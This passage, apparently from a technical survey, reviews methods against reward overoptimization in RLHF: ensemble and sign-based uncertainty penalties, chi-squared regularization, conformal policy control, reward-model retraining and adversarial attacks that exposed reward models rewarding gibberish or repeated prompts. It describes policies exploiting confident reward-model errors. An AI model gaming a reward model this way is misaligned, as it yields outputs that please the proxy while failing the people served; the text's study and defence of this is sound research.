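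The reward models learned from a gold model's labels, and the researchers then measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a human-written one. The first four columns are for summaries and the last two for general instructions from AlpacaFarm:

| Training method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, instructions | Qwen 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
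| None (starting policy) | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Supported tokens only | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

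The ensemble variance penalty did worse than no penalty in all four summary settings, and on Pythia 1B it left the policy worse than before training. This contrasts sharply with the results from 2023. To keep the total size comparable, the ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model used by other methods. This doesn't fully explain the poor results, since larger members didn't help on Pythia 1B.

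On instructions, ordinary training damaged both policies. The variance penalty prevented most of the damage, but the policies ended up only about as good as they were before training. SignCert-PO did better than the starting policy in every column, although on instructions with Qwen 3B the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

No penalty was best in every setting. The method from Dai and colleagues that avoids tokens unsupported by the preference data was best in one setting and much worse than ordinary training in two others. Some results come from a single training run. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's configuration by its gold win rate, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

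SignCert-PO may not work by measuring uncertainty. It allows the same change to the weights in every direction, however many relevant examples the training data contain. Since $A_j$ equals $\theta^\top(f_j - \bar f)$, dividing by the length of $f_j - \bar f$ leaves only the angle between that difference and $\theta$. The method therefore treats a response as most reliable when it differs from the others in the direction that the reward model scores highest, but a response that purely exploits a learned bias could differ in the same way.

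The measured signs were nevertheless more accurate. During ordinary training on summaries, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell toward 50%, while with SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. That accuracy is still poor, but it was enough to keep the gold reward from collapsing.

### Penalizing unlikely responses instead of uncertain ones

Another approach keeps the scores unchanged and limits how much more likely any response can become. KL penalties do this weakly. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy raised the probability of extreme responses from one in a trillion to one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence would have been very large for the same change.

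Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze such a penalty for selection among sampled responses. Let $w$ be the likelihood ratio between the new policy $\pi$ and the reference policy, and let $C$ be its average over the new policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence, as they define it, is $(C-1)/2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r]\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w\,|\hat r - r|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\hat r - r)^2]} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C},$$

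where $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. The bound holds wherever the errors are, even if every uncertainty estimate misses them.

For best-of-64, $C$ is $64^2/127$, or about 32, so the average error can't exceed $5.7\varepsilon$. If one response in a million is overrated by one point and the others have no error, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the bound is about 0.006. In the catastrophic example, $C$ was about a million and the bound was $1{,}000\varepsilon$.

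The policy that maximizes proxy reward minus $\eta$ times the chi-squared divergence has likelihood ratio

$$w(x,y) = \max\left(0, \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c(x)}{\eta}\right),$$

where the threshold $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio grows linearly with the proxy reward. With a KL penalty, it grows exponentially.

Suppose half of the reference policy's responses have a proxy reward of 0, almost all the others have 1, and an exploit that occurs once in a million responses has 2. With a coefficient of 0.1, optimizing under either a KL or a chi-squared penalty removes all or nearly all of the responses with a reward of 0 and roughly doubles the share of those with 1. The exploit then makes up about 4% of responses under the KL penalty, but only 12 in a million under the chi-squared penalty.

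Huang and colleagues' algorithm, inference-time pessimism, samples from this policy without training it. It estimates $c(x)$ from a set of $N$ responses, then accepts each sampled response with probability proportional to $w$. Drawing more responses improves the approximation without making the selection more aggressive, whereas in best-of-N, $N$ controls both.

The guarantee compares the result with any policy $\pi^*$ that has high true reward. If $C^*$ is the average likelihood ratio for $\pi^*$, the shortfall in true reward is at most a constant times

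$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \eta\,C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\eta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting $\eta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}$ makes all three terms equal to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also prove that best-of-N can have a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ no matter how $N$ is chosen. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring the other factors, the shortfall is about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

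A developer can't set $\eta$ exactly this way, because $C^*$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown. Since $\varepsilon$ only concerns the reference policy, the developer can estimate it from held-out ratings, unless the annotators' ratings are biased.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems with checkable answers, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 made accuracy on grade-school mathematics 5.6% worse than a random response. Inference-time pessimism made it 0.9% better, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, pessimism improved accuracy by 12.0% and 12.4%, compared with 12.1% and 13.1% for best-of-N. So the method prevented harm with the weakest reward model but did not improve on best-of-N with the strongest two. They also used the best $\eta$ but did not tune $N$.

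Hsu and colleagues argue that inference-time pessimism is too conservative. In their experiments with up to 1,024 responses, the true reward it achieved stopped rising early, even when the reward model was good enough to support more selection. Their method, Best-of-Tails, adjusts its caution to each prompt by moving between KL and chi-squared regularization. It reached higher peak correctness on mathematics and science questions and higher peak gold reward on AlpacaFarm.

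The objection is partly right. With a fixed $\eta$, the algorithm is supposed to stop improving, and a developer who chose a large $\eta$ will lose useful gains. But Hsu and colleagues write the rule without the threshold $c(x)$, which makes each response's weight proportional to its proxy reward. If proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this version can't raise their average above 0.67, however many responses the developer draws. The original rule with $\eta = 0.02$ raises it to 0.93. If the experiments also left out the threshold, the omission caused some of the excessive caution.

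### How much divergence the data can support

A fixed limit on divergence does not account for how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) examines how the limit should grow with the number of preference comparisons.

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy chooses a suitable response after seeing $n$ comparisons. If its KL divergence from a policy that ignores rewards is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward is at most

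$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

One part of the minimum follows from the fact that a KL divergence of $K$ can shift the average of a normal distribution by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other follows from the size of the dataset, since $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ different responses, of which about $2pn$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pn$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pn)}$ above average. The paper also constructs datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, including with noisy labels.

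With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.001$, the data support about 6.4 nats, which corresponds to best-of-1,600. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 nats more and raises the maximum gain from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. This is a discouraging rate of return. (The value of $p$ is invented for this example, and nobody knows it for real prompts.)

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward across best-of-N budgets up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\log n$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, while one in $\sqrt{n}$ explained only 80.3%. The pattern was similar for larger proxies, for noisy labels, and when they reweighted sampled responses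 to imitate a KL-penalized policy.

These fits concern the height of the peak, so they support a rule for the divergence budget only indirectly. The theory also doesn't predict that true reward falls beyond the budget. The proxy in the researchers' construction is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy further neither raises nor lowers true reward. With real reward models, true reward can start to fall before the budget is reached. The experiments also didn't train any policies, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a budget of 6.4 nats wouldn't transfer to PPO.

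### Penalties against early stopping and a tuned KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early, so both are natural baselines for an uncertainty penalty. An uncertainty penalty can in principle reach a better policy than early stopping because it changes how the policy trains, while early stopping can only return a policy from the ordinary training run.

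Ono and colleagues observed this on summaries. Gold reward in the ordinary run peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold reward than that peak, at a much smaller divergence. It also beat ordinary training with the same KL coefficient at 0.005 and 0.01, but both collapsed at 0.001. They didn't test coefficients above 0.01, so a stronger KL penalty might have narrowed the gap. In the 2023 ensemble experiments, a strong KL penalty did prevent the collapse, but it produced less improvement than a weak penalty combined with pessimism.

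Penalties helped most when the reward model was poor. SignCert-PO had its largest advantage when Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on 116,000 pairs, the smallest amount they tried, and the advantage shrank with more data. On summaries with Qwen 3B, ordinary training already won 90% of comparisons, and none of the penalties raised that by more than about one percentage point.

A penalty also needs tuning, and the experiments above mostly tuned it against gold reward. A developer without a gold reward would have to collect new human judgments of the optimized policy's responses. The developer could also use those judgments to decide when to stop training or which KL coefficient to use. A fair test would therefore give each method the same number of new labels, but these comparisons don't. The ensemble penalties from 2023 have an advantage here because they worked over a wide range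 of settings, although their poor results in 2026 suggest this doesn't hold for every task.

Confident errors are the hardest case because an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share. If five reward models all give an exploit a score of 4, then the mean, the minimum, the variance rule and the entropic formula all return 4.

Penalizing uncertainty can even favor the exploit. Suppose an honest response has a mean score of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the exploit has a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 0. The honest response ranks higher by mean score, but subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 3.5, so the exploit ranks higher. Policies trained with this penalty may therefore shift from errors that the ensemble can detect toward ones that it can't.

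The experiments by Coste, Ono and their colleagues understate this risk because their reward models had no annotator bias to learn. Chi-squared regularization is less exposed to it because its bound accounts for all errors, including confident ones. But if annotators have taught the reward model to overrate long answers throughout the reference policy's normal range, $\varepsilon$ is large from the start, and the bound allows a correspondingly large loss.

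## Can conformal methods limit how far a policy moves?

Developers must choose the coefficients for penalties and divergence limits, and they can't tell from a KL coefficient of 0.01 how many responses will be badly overrated. It would be more natural to limit the errors themselves, for example by requiring that the reward model overrate at most 10% of responses by more than a point. Conformal methods can turn such a limit into a restriction on the policy.

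Weighted conformal prediction takes the policy as given and widens its intervals as the policy moves away from the calibration data. The alternative reverses this usual order by fixing the acceptable risk first, then choosing the policy that moves furthest while the calibration data can still bound its risk at that level.

Choosing among many candidate policies by their estimated risk brings back the winner's curse. Suppose a developer estimates each candidate's risk by reweighting the calibration responses, then picks the policy that moves furthest while its estimated risk stays within the limit. With many candidates, some will pass only because their risk was underestimated.

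Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*. Bayesian optimization uses a probabilistic model to choose the next experiment, and they restricted the search to regions where the conformal prediction sets had limited width. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that this method could control only miscoverage. It was also circular, because the prediction sets and the search policy depended on each other. No theory at the time covered several rounds of search, where each round's data depend on the earlier ones.

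### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the coverage guarantee to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that a developer has a setting $\lambda$, where larger values are more cautious. Each of $n$ calibration examples has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ that never exceeds $B$. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

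$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Suppose a developer lowers every predicted reward by $\lambda$ points. The loss is how many points the lowered prediction exceeds the annotator's rating by, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. With 99 rated responses and a limit of 0.1 on the average loss, the developer chooses the smallest $\lambda$ at which the 99 losses add up to 9 or less. A new response can add at most 1, so the average over all 100 is at most 0.1.

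The proof compares this choice with one that requires knowing the new example's loss. Let $\lambda'$ be the smallest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss at $\lambda'$ is at most $\alpha$. The method replaces the unknown loss with $B$, so its choice is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. If greater caution never raises the loss, the expected loss at that choice is also at most $\alpha$.

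If the loss is 1 for a missed rating and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested other losses, such as the share of a polyp's pixels that an image model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits.

The last step of the proof fails if a more cautious setting can have a higher loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrate this with settings whose losses are independent coin flips. Suppose there are 1,000 settings that each cause harm 20% of the time, and one that is completely safe. The risk limit is 10%, and there are 99 calibration examples. Each harmful setting has only a 0.27% chance of passing the test by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is 93%. When that happens, the method picks a harmful setting, so the actual risk is about 19%.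 With enough settings that are more harmful than these, the risk can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

One remedy is to replace each loss with its highest value at the current setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the result can be far too cautious. Several papers from 2026 propose alternatives. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof uses monotonic losses only to keep the chosen setting stable when the data change slightly. This stability is what controls the risk, so other stable algorithms can work without monotonic losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead gives a limit on how far the risk can exceed its target for any bounded loss.

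### Clipping the likelihood ratio

When the setting controls a policy, the loss from any particular response is fixed, and the developer can change only how often the policy gives that response. For example, a false medical claim is equally false under every policy, but some policies make it less often.

Conformal Policy Control starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average loss is known to be within the limit. For a language model this would usually be the reference policy. The developer collects responses from it, labels their losses and sets some aside for calibration. Any training method can then produce the optimized policy $\pi_t$. The method interpolates between the two policies by clipping the likelihood ratio at a bound $\beta$:

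$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y|x) = \frac{\min\{\pi_t(y|x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(y|x)\}}{\psi(\beta)},$$

where $\psi(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose there are three possible actions and only the third is harmful. With a risk limit of 0.2, the bound is $\beta = 0.75$:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (harmful) |
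|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimized policy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| After clipping | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| After rescaling | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The clipped probabilities add up to 0.375, so rescaling divides each by 0.375. No action ends up more than $0.75/0.375 = 2$ times as likely as under the safe policy. The second action is still twice as likely as the first, as it is under the optimized policy. Mixing the two policies until the harm reached 0.2 would give (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), which loses most of the optimized policy's improvement.

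### Finding the bound from calibration data

In practice the developer doesn't know the harm rates and has to estimate them from the calibration set. If all the calibration responses come from the safe policy, response $i$ gets the weight $w_i = \min\{\pi_t/\pi_0, \beta\}$. The estimated risk is

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \beta B}{\sum_i w_i + \beta},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the response's loss. The terms with $\beta$ alone are an allowance for the next response. Nobody has seen that response yet, so the method gives it the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.

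With 100 calibration responses in exactly the safe policy's proportions and $B = 1$, the allowance lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.68, and the harmful action's probability is 18.5%. With only ten calibration responses, the bound is 0.20 and that probability is 11%, so the policy hardly moves from the safe one.

The allowance limits the policy even if none of the calibration responses is harmful. No response can become more than about $n\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times as likely as it was under the safe policy. With 999 calibration responses and a limit of 10%, this factor is 111, the same weight at which a 90% weighted conformal interval becomes infinite. An exploit that the safe policy writes once in a million responses is probably missing from the calibration set, but it can still appear at most about once in 9,000 responses, and a limit on KL divergence gives no comparable protection against it.

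The method tries values of $\beta$ from the smallest upward and stops before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. The search order matters because the risk can rise and then fall as $\beta$ increases. If only the second action in the table were harmful, the risk would start at 30%, climb to 55% at $\beta = 0.67$ and end at 20% under the fully optimized policy. With a limit of 35% and plenty of data, the search would stop at $\beta = 0.22$ and never reach the optimized policy, although that policy is safer than the starting point. In exchange, a risk estimate that is low by chance at a larger $\beta$ cannot determine the result.

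The developer generates a response by rejection sampling, which avoids computing $\psi(\beta)$. The optimized policy proposes a response, and the developer keeps it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$ and otherwise draws again. In the three-action example, this rule keeps every proposal of the first two actions and 11% of the proposals of the third, so a response takes 2.7 draws on average. It would take two draws if the safe policy made the proposals, with a different acceptance rule.

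### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the resulting policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

The stability term $\varepsilon$ is the expected relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration point replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, $B$ is 1, and the replacement changes $\beta$ by 5% on average, the guaranteed limit is 0.24 instead of 0.20.

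Replacing a single calibration response can change $\beta$ substantially. In the example, ten of the 100 calibration responses are harmful. Replacing one of the responses that took the first action with another harmful one lowers $\beta$ from 0.68 to 0.55. The harmful action's true probability changes much less, from 18.5% to 17%, so the bound can be pessimistic.

Some term of this kind is necessary. A related method in the same paper, generalized conformal risk control, applies the safe-to-bold search to losses that depend directly on a setting. The paper gives an example with three loss curves where this method's average loss is 1.5 times the limit, because whichever curve is left out of the calibration data, the search stops where that curve is highest.

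With clipping, a 1% change in $\beta$ changes any response's probability by at most about 1%, whatever the loss. But in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, if rewards span 10 points and the KL coefficient $\tau$ is 0.1, a 1% change in $\tau$ can change a response's probability by a factor of up to about 2.7. A more general version of the theorem covers such settings, but its stability term would then be so large that the bound might guarantee nothing.

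The theorem also requires exact weights. These are easy to calculate when all calibration data come from one safe policy, but after several rounds of optimization they require a sum over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead approximate the weights by treating all past responses as draws from one mixture of the past policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of responses, which can miss the true maximum. The theorem doesn't cover either approximation, so the evidence that the method works in later rounds comes from experiments.

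### Experiments with facts, data points and sequences

The medical experiment filters claims out of finished answers and doesn't change a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer. The method removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

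A stricter threshold can increase this loss. If an answer contains a false claim with confidence 0.9 and a true one with confidence 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 keeps both, so half of the kept claims are false. A threshold of 0.85 keeps only the false one.

Over 25 random splits, generalized conformal risk control kept the average share of false claims at or below each target from 0.5% to 10%. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives and often many more. Its theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it requires losses that change gradually with the threshold, and this loss jumps whenever the threshold removes a claim.

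In the active-learning experiments, Conformal Policy Control governed which records a regression model learned from next, using three datasets of 1,503 to 33,005 records. The unconstrained policy preferred records on which the model was most uncertain, and the researchers defined feasibility so that unusual records were often infeasible. With a limit of 20%, the method controlled the share of infeasible choices while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error was lower than without the constraint. But each run selected only ten records and began with about ten calibration points. By the calculation above, no record could at first become more than about 2.5 times as likely to be selected.

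The experiment closest to RLHF used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens, a task that imitates protein design. A sequence scores well if it contains certain spaced patterns but is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighboring tokens. The researchers trained the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then optimized it with 20 rounds of DPO.

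Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept it near the chosen limit while the scores still improved. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the policy wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible ones. These limits are loose by the standards of most safety applications.

These results show that the method can restrain a policy during repeated optimization, at least when an exact rule identifies the harm. None of the experiments uses a reward model trained on preferences, and the 32-token sequences are far shorter than a typical chat response.

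### Controlling the risk with high probability

Conformal Policy Control guarantees that risk stays within a limit on average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. With a limit of 10%, the guarantee would hold even if half the calibration sets led to policies with a risk of 4% and half to policies with a risk of 16%. A developer has only one calibration set and would probably prefer a guarantee that the chosen policy's risk has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding 10%.

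*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing from a finite list of candidate policies, which might differ in temperature or in how readily they refuse to answer. The method estimates each candidate's risk and adds a safety margin. The margin has to cover the largest underestimate among the candidates, so the developer can pick any policy whose total is within the risk limit and avoid the winner's curse. If no candidate is within the limit, the developer keeps using a known safe policy.

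To find the margin, the method calculates how much each calibration response contributes to the error in a candidate's estimated risk. It multiplies these contributions by random draws from a standard normal distribution, adds them up for each candidate and records the highest total. Repeating this many times approximates the distribution of the worst underestimate. For a 5% failure rate, the margin is the 95th percentile of that distribution.

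The method also uses a new approximation for the multi-round weights. It builds a table of the probability of each response under each round's policy, with a row for each policy and a column for each response. It then alternately rescales the rows and columns until every row and column adds up to 1, because each round produced one response and each response came from one round. The last row gives the weights for the candidate policy. Guo and colleagues report that the approximation error was small in their tests.

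Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows, while the theorem for Conformal Policy Control holds for any number of calibration points but includes the stability term. Their guarantee also assumes that every policy gives every action a fixed minimum probability. That is reasonable for a diagnosis with two options, but a language model has so many possible responses that the minimum would have to be practically zero.

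The researchers tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and SafetyBench, a set of safety questions that a language model could answer or decline. In all three tests, it had the lowest risk of the methods compared and usually kept the risk below the limit. The SafetyBench test used a fixed series of model checkpoints, so the collected data did not influence later policies.

They also repeated the medical experiment with 1,000 random splits. Generalized conformal risk control retained more claims than the new method, but it didn't keep the risk below the target in a large enough share of the splits. Learn Then Test, an older method that gives a high-probability guarantee for independent data, met that requirement but was much more conservative.

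### What a reward model would need

To apply Conformal Policy Control to a reward model, a developer would need a bounded loss and true quality labels for a sample of the reference policy's responses. The loss could be 1 if the reward model's score overstates quality by more than a chosen margin, and 0 otherwise. Preference data don't determine each prompt's offset, so the overstatement has to be measured relative to a baseline response. For example, if the score favors a response over the baseline by 3 points and the true difference is 1, the overstatement is 2.

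Suppose 20 of 999 calibration responses have a loss of 1, the limit is 10%, and optimization favors those 20 as strongly as the bound permits. The allowance adds one more such response. If $c$ is the largest factor by which any response can become more likely, the method requires

$$\frac{21c}{999 + c} \le 0.1,$$

which gives a $c$ of about 4.8. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy then can't exceed $\log 4.8$, or about 1.6 nats. Best-of-4 sampling would stay within this cap and best-of-5 would not. If optimization did not favor the overrated responses, the data would support a larger bound.

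The cap also limits harmless changes of wording, so the method might prevent most of an improvement because of differences unrelated to reward.

Varied prompts cause a further problem because the clipped policy needs a separate constant $\psi$ for each prompt, but the published algorithm estimates only one. Suppose the two policies are identical on half the prompts and overlap by only 1% on the rest, and $\beta$ is 1. With a single constant, calibration responses to the second half of the prompts get about 1% of the total weight instead of 50%. If 40% of the clipped policy's responses to those prompts are harmful and none of its other responses are, the true risk is 20%, but the estimate before the allowance is about 0.4%. A developer could correct this by estimating $\psi$ for every prompt, but that requires many more samples from the policies.

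The choice of loss also determines what the guarantee covers. A limit on overrated responses doesn't prevent the average true reward from falling, since the policy could write mediocre responses that the reward model scores correctly. A loss of 1 for any response worse than a fresh draw from the reference policy would measure such a fall more directly. But the reference policy itself would lose half of these comparisons, apart from ties, so the limit could not be much below 50%. The guarantee also doesn't account for any bias that the labelers share with the reward model, such as favoring long answers.

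## Does updating the reward model during training restore reliability?

Limiting how far a policy moves does not correct the reward model's errors. A developer can instead update the reward model as the policy changes, to keep its scores accurate for the responses the policy now writes. Reweighting the old labels towards those responses adds no information, so it can only help a model that made poor use of the labels it had. Training on the new responses without labels gives the model examples of what the policy writes, but no evidence of whether people would like them. New labels provide that evidence, so they can correct confident errors that the old data does not contradict. None of these updates removes the annotators' own biases.

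### Reweighting the old labels

A reward model can be wrong about the optimized policy's responses even with unlimited labels for the reference policy's responses. Suppose a reward model can use only length, with a single weight for each extra paragraph. In 90% of the reference policy's pairs, annotators compare a two-paragraph answer with a one-paragraph answer and prefer the longer one 80% of the time. In the other 10%, they compare three paragraphs with two and prefer the longer answer only 20% of the time. The model fits best by giving the longer answer a 74% chance of winning in every pair, and more pairs like these would not change that. If the optimized policy reverses the proportions, the best-fitting chance falls to 26%, and in 90% of the new pairs the old model favors the answer that annotators usually reject.

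Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace overoptimization to this kind of misspecification, where the model's best compromise depends on which responses are common. Their method multiplies each pair's training loss by the pair's likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\big], \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_{w,i}|x_i)\,\pi(y_{l,i}|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}|x_i)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}|x_i)}.$$

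In the example, the weights are 1/9 for the shorter pairs and 9 for the longer ones, and the weighted fit gives the correct 26% without new labels. But this model is wrong about one- and two-paragraph answers, so the developer has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. A model flexible enough to represent the true reward wouldn't need the weights if it had enough data. Weighting also can't help with a kind of response that is missing from the old data.

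Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of old pairs grows, the weighted model's loss on the current policy's pairs approaches the lowest loss such a model can reach. But their error bound is proportional to the largest weight. A pair's weight is the product of two likelihood ratios, and these ratios already vary enormously for long texts. In best-of-16, a response's weight is at most 16, so a pair's can reach 256. At that weight, keeping the bound as tight as it would be without weights takes about 65,000 times as many pairs.

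To keep the weights from varying too much, the researchers raise them to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its influence, so the method is close to ordinary training, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

The policies still improved when the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With Pythia 1B, policies beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. With Qwen 1.5B, the figures were 89.6% and 80.5%. On short instructions, the gains were only about three points.

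Much of this gain may come from a change to the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues also reset at each stage to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The ablations don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it is hard to say how much the weights contribute.

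### Learning from unlabeled responses

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model on labeled responses from one source and unlabeled responses from another. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to score the two groups' features as differently as possible, while the rest of the network learns to shrink that difference and still predict the labels. The gap between the critic's average scores for the two groups estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's features would have to move to match the other's.

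The researchers give a bound for a reward function that changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance:

$$\text{error on the new source} \;\le\; \text{error on the labeled source} + \tfrac{K}{2} \times \text{Wasserstein distance}.$$

As stated, this needs a further assumption about the true preferences. Adding "not" to a question barely changes the text but can reverse which answer is right. A reward model that ignores the word will then be right about one version and wrong about the other. Also, the bound uses the distance between the texts, while training reduces the distance between their features.

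That difference could cause harm with an optimized policy. Suppose half of the old responses were good and half bad, and half of the new ones are exploits. The network could match the two groups perfectly by giving exploits the same features as good old responses. The critic would then detect no difference, and the reward model would overrate every exploit. Matching the groups also erases the differences that a novelty detector relies on.

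DIAL did well on fixed test sets where the same preferences plausibly hold for the labeled data and the test data. Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labeled data were in English and the test data in Korean, Thai or Chinese, and from 84.5% to 92.0% with only ten labeled examples. Transfer from short arguments to whole student essays was harder: the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.508 to 0.556, while a model trained on labeled essays reached 0.855. Wu and Choudhury didn't optimize a policy against the reward models in these tests.

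A reward model can also label the new responses itself. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses to each prompt and estimates the average reward for that prompt. It treats responses that score clearly above the average as good and those clearly below it as bad, then trains the reward model to widen the gap. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the win rate of policies trained with the updated model rose from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The paper presents the training as a contest in which the policy exposes the reward model's weaknesses, but the loss uses the reward model's own labels, so training can reinforce a confident mistake. If an exploit scores 10 where the average is 3, for example, the procedure labels it good and pushes its score higher.

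*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds the policy's hidden states to the reward model's input and updates the reward model after each round of policy training. This could help the reward model follow changes in the policy, but the method collects no new human judgments.

### Searching for responses that deserve a low score

Adversarial training looks for the reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate language model to attack a reward model $r_1$, with a second reward model $r_2$ as a check. The attacker's reward is

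$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x),\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score of ordinary responses to the prompt and $C$ is large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. At those values the attacker mostly searches for text that $r_2$ scores very low while $r_1$ still rates it above average.

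The researchers kept only responses with unusually high disagreement and paired each with an ordinary response, which they labeled as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The attacks exposed strange errors in leading reward models of the time. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on these models, respectively.

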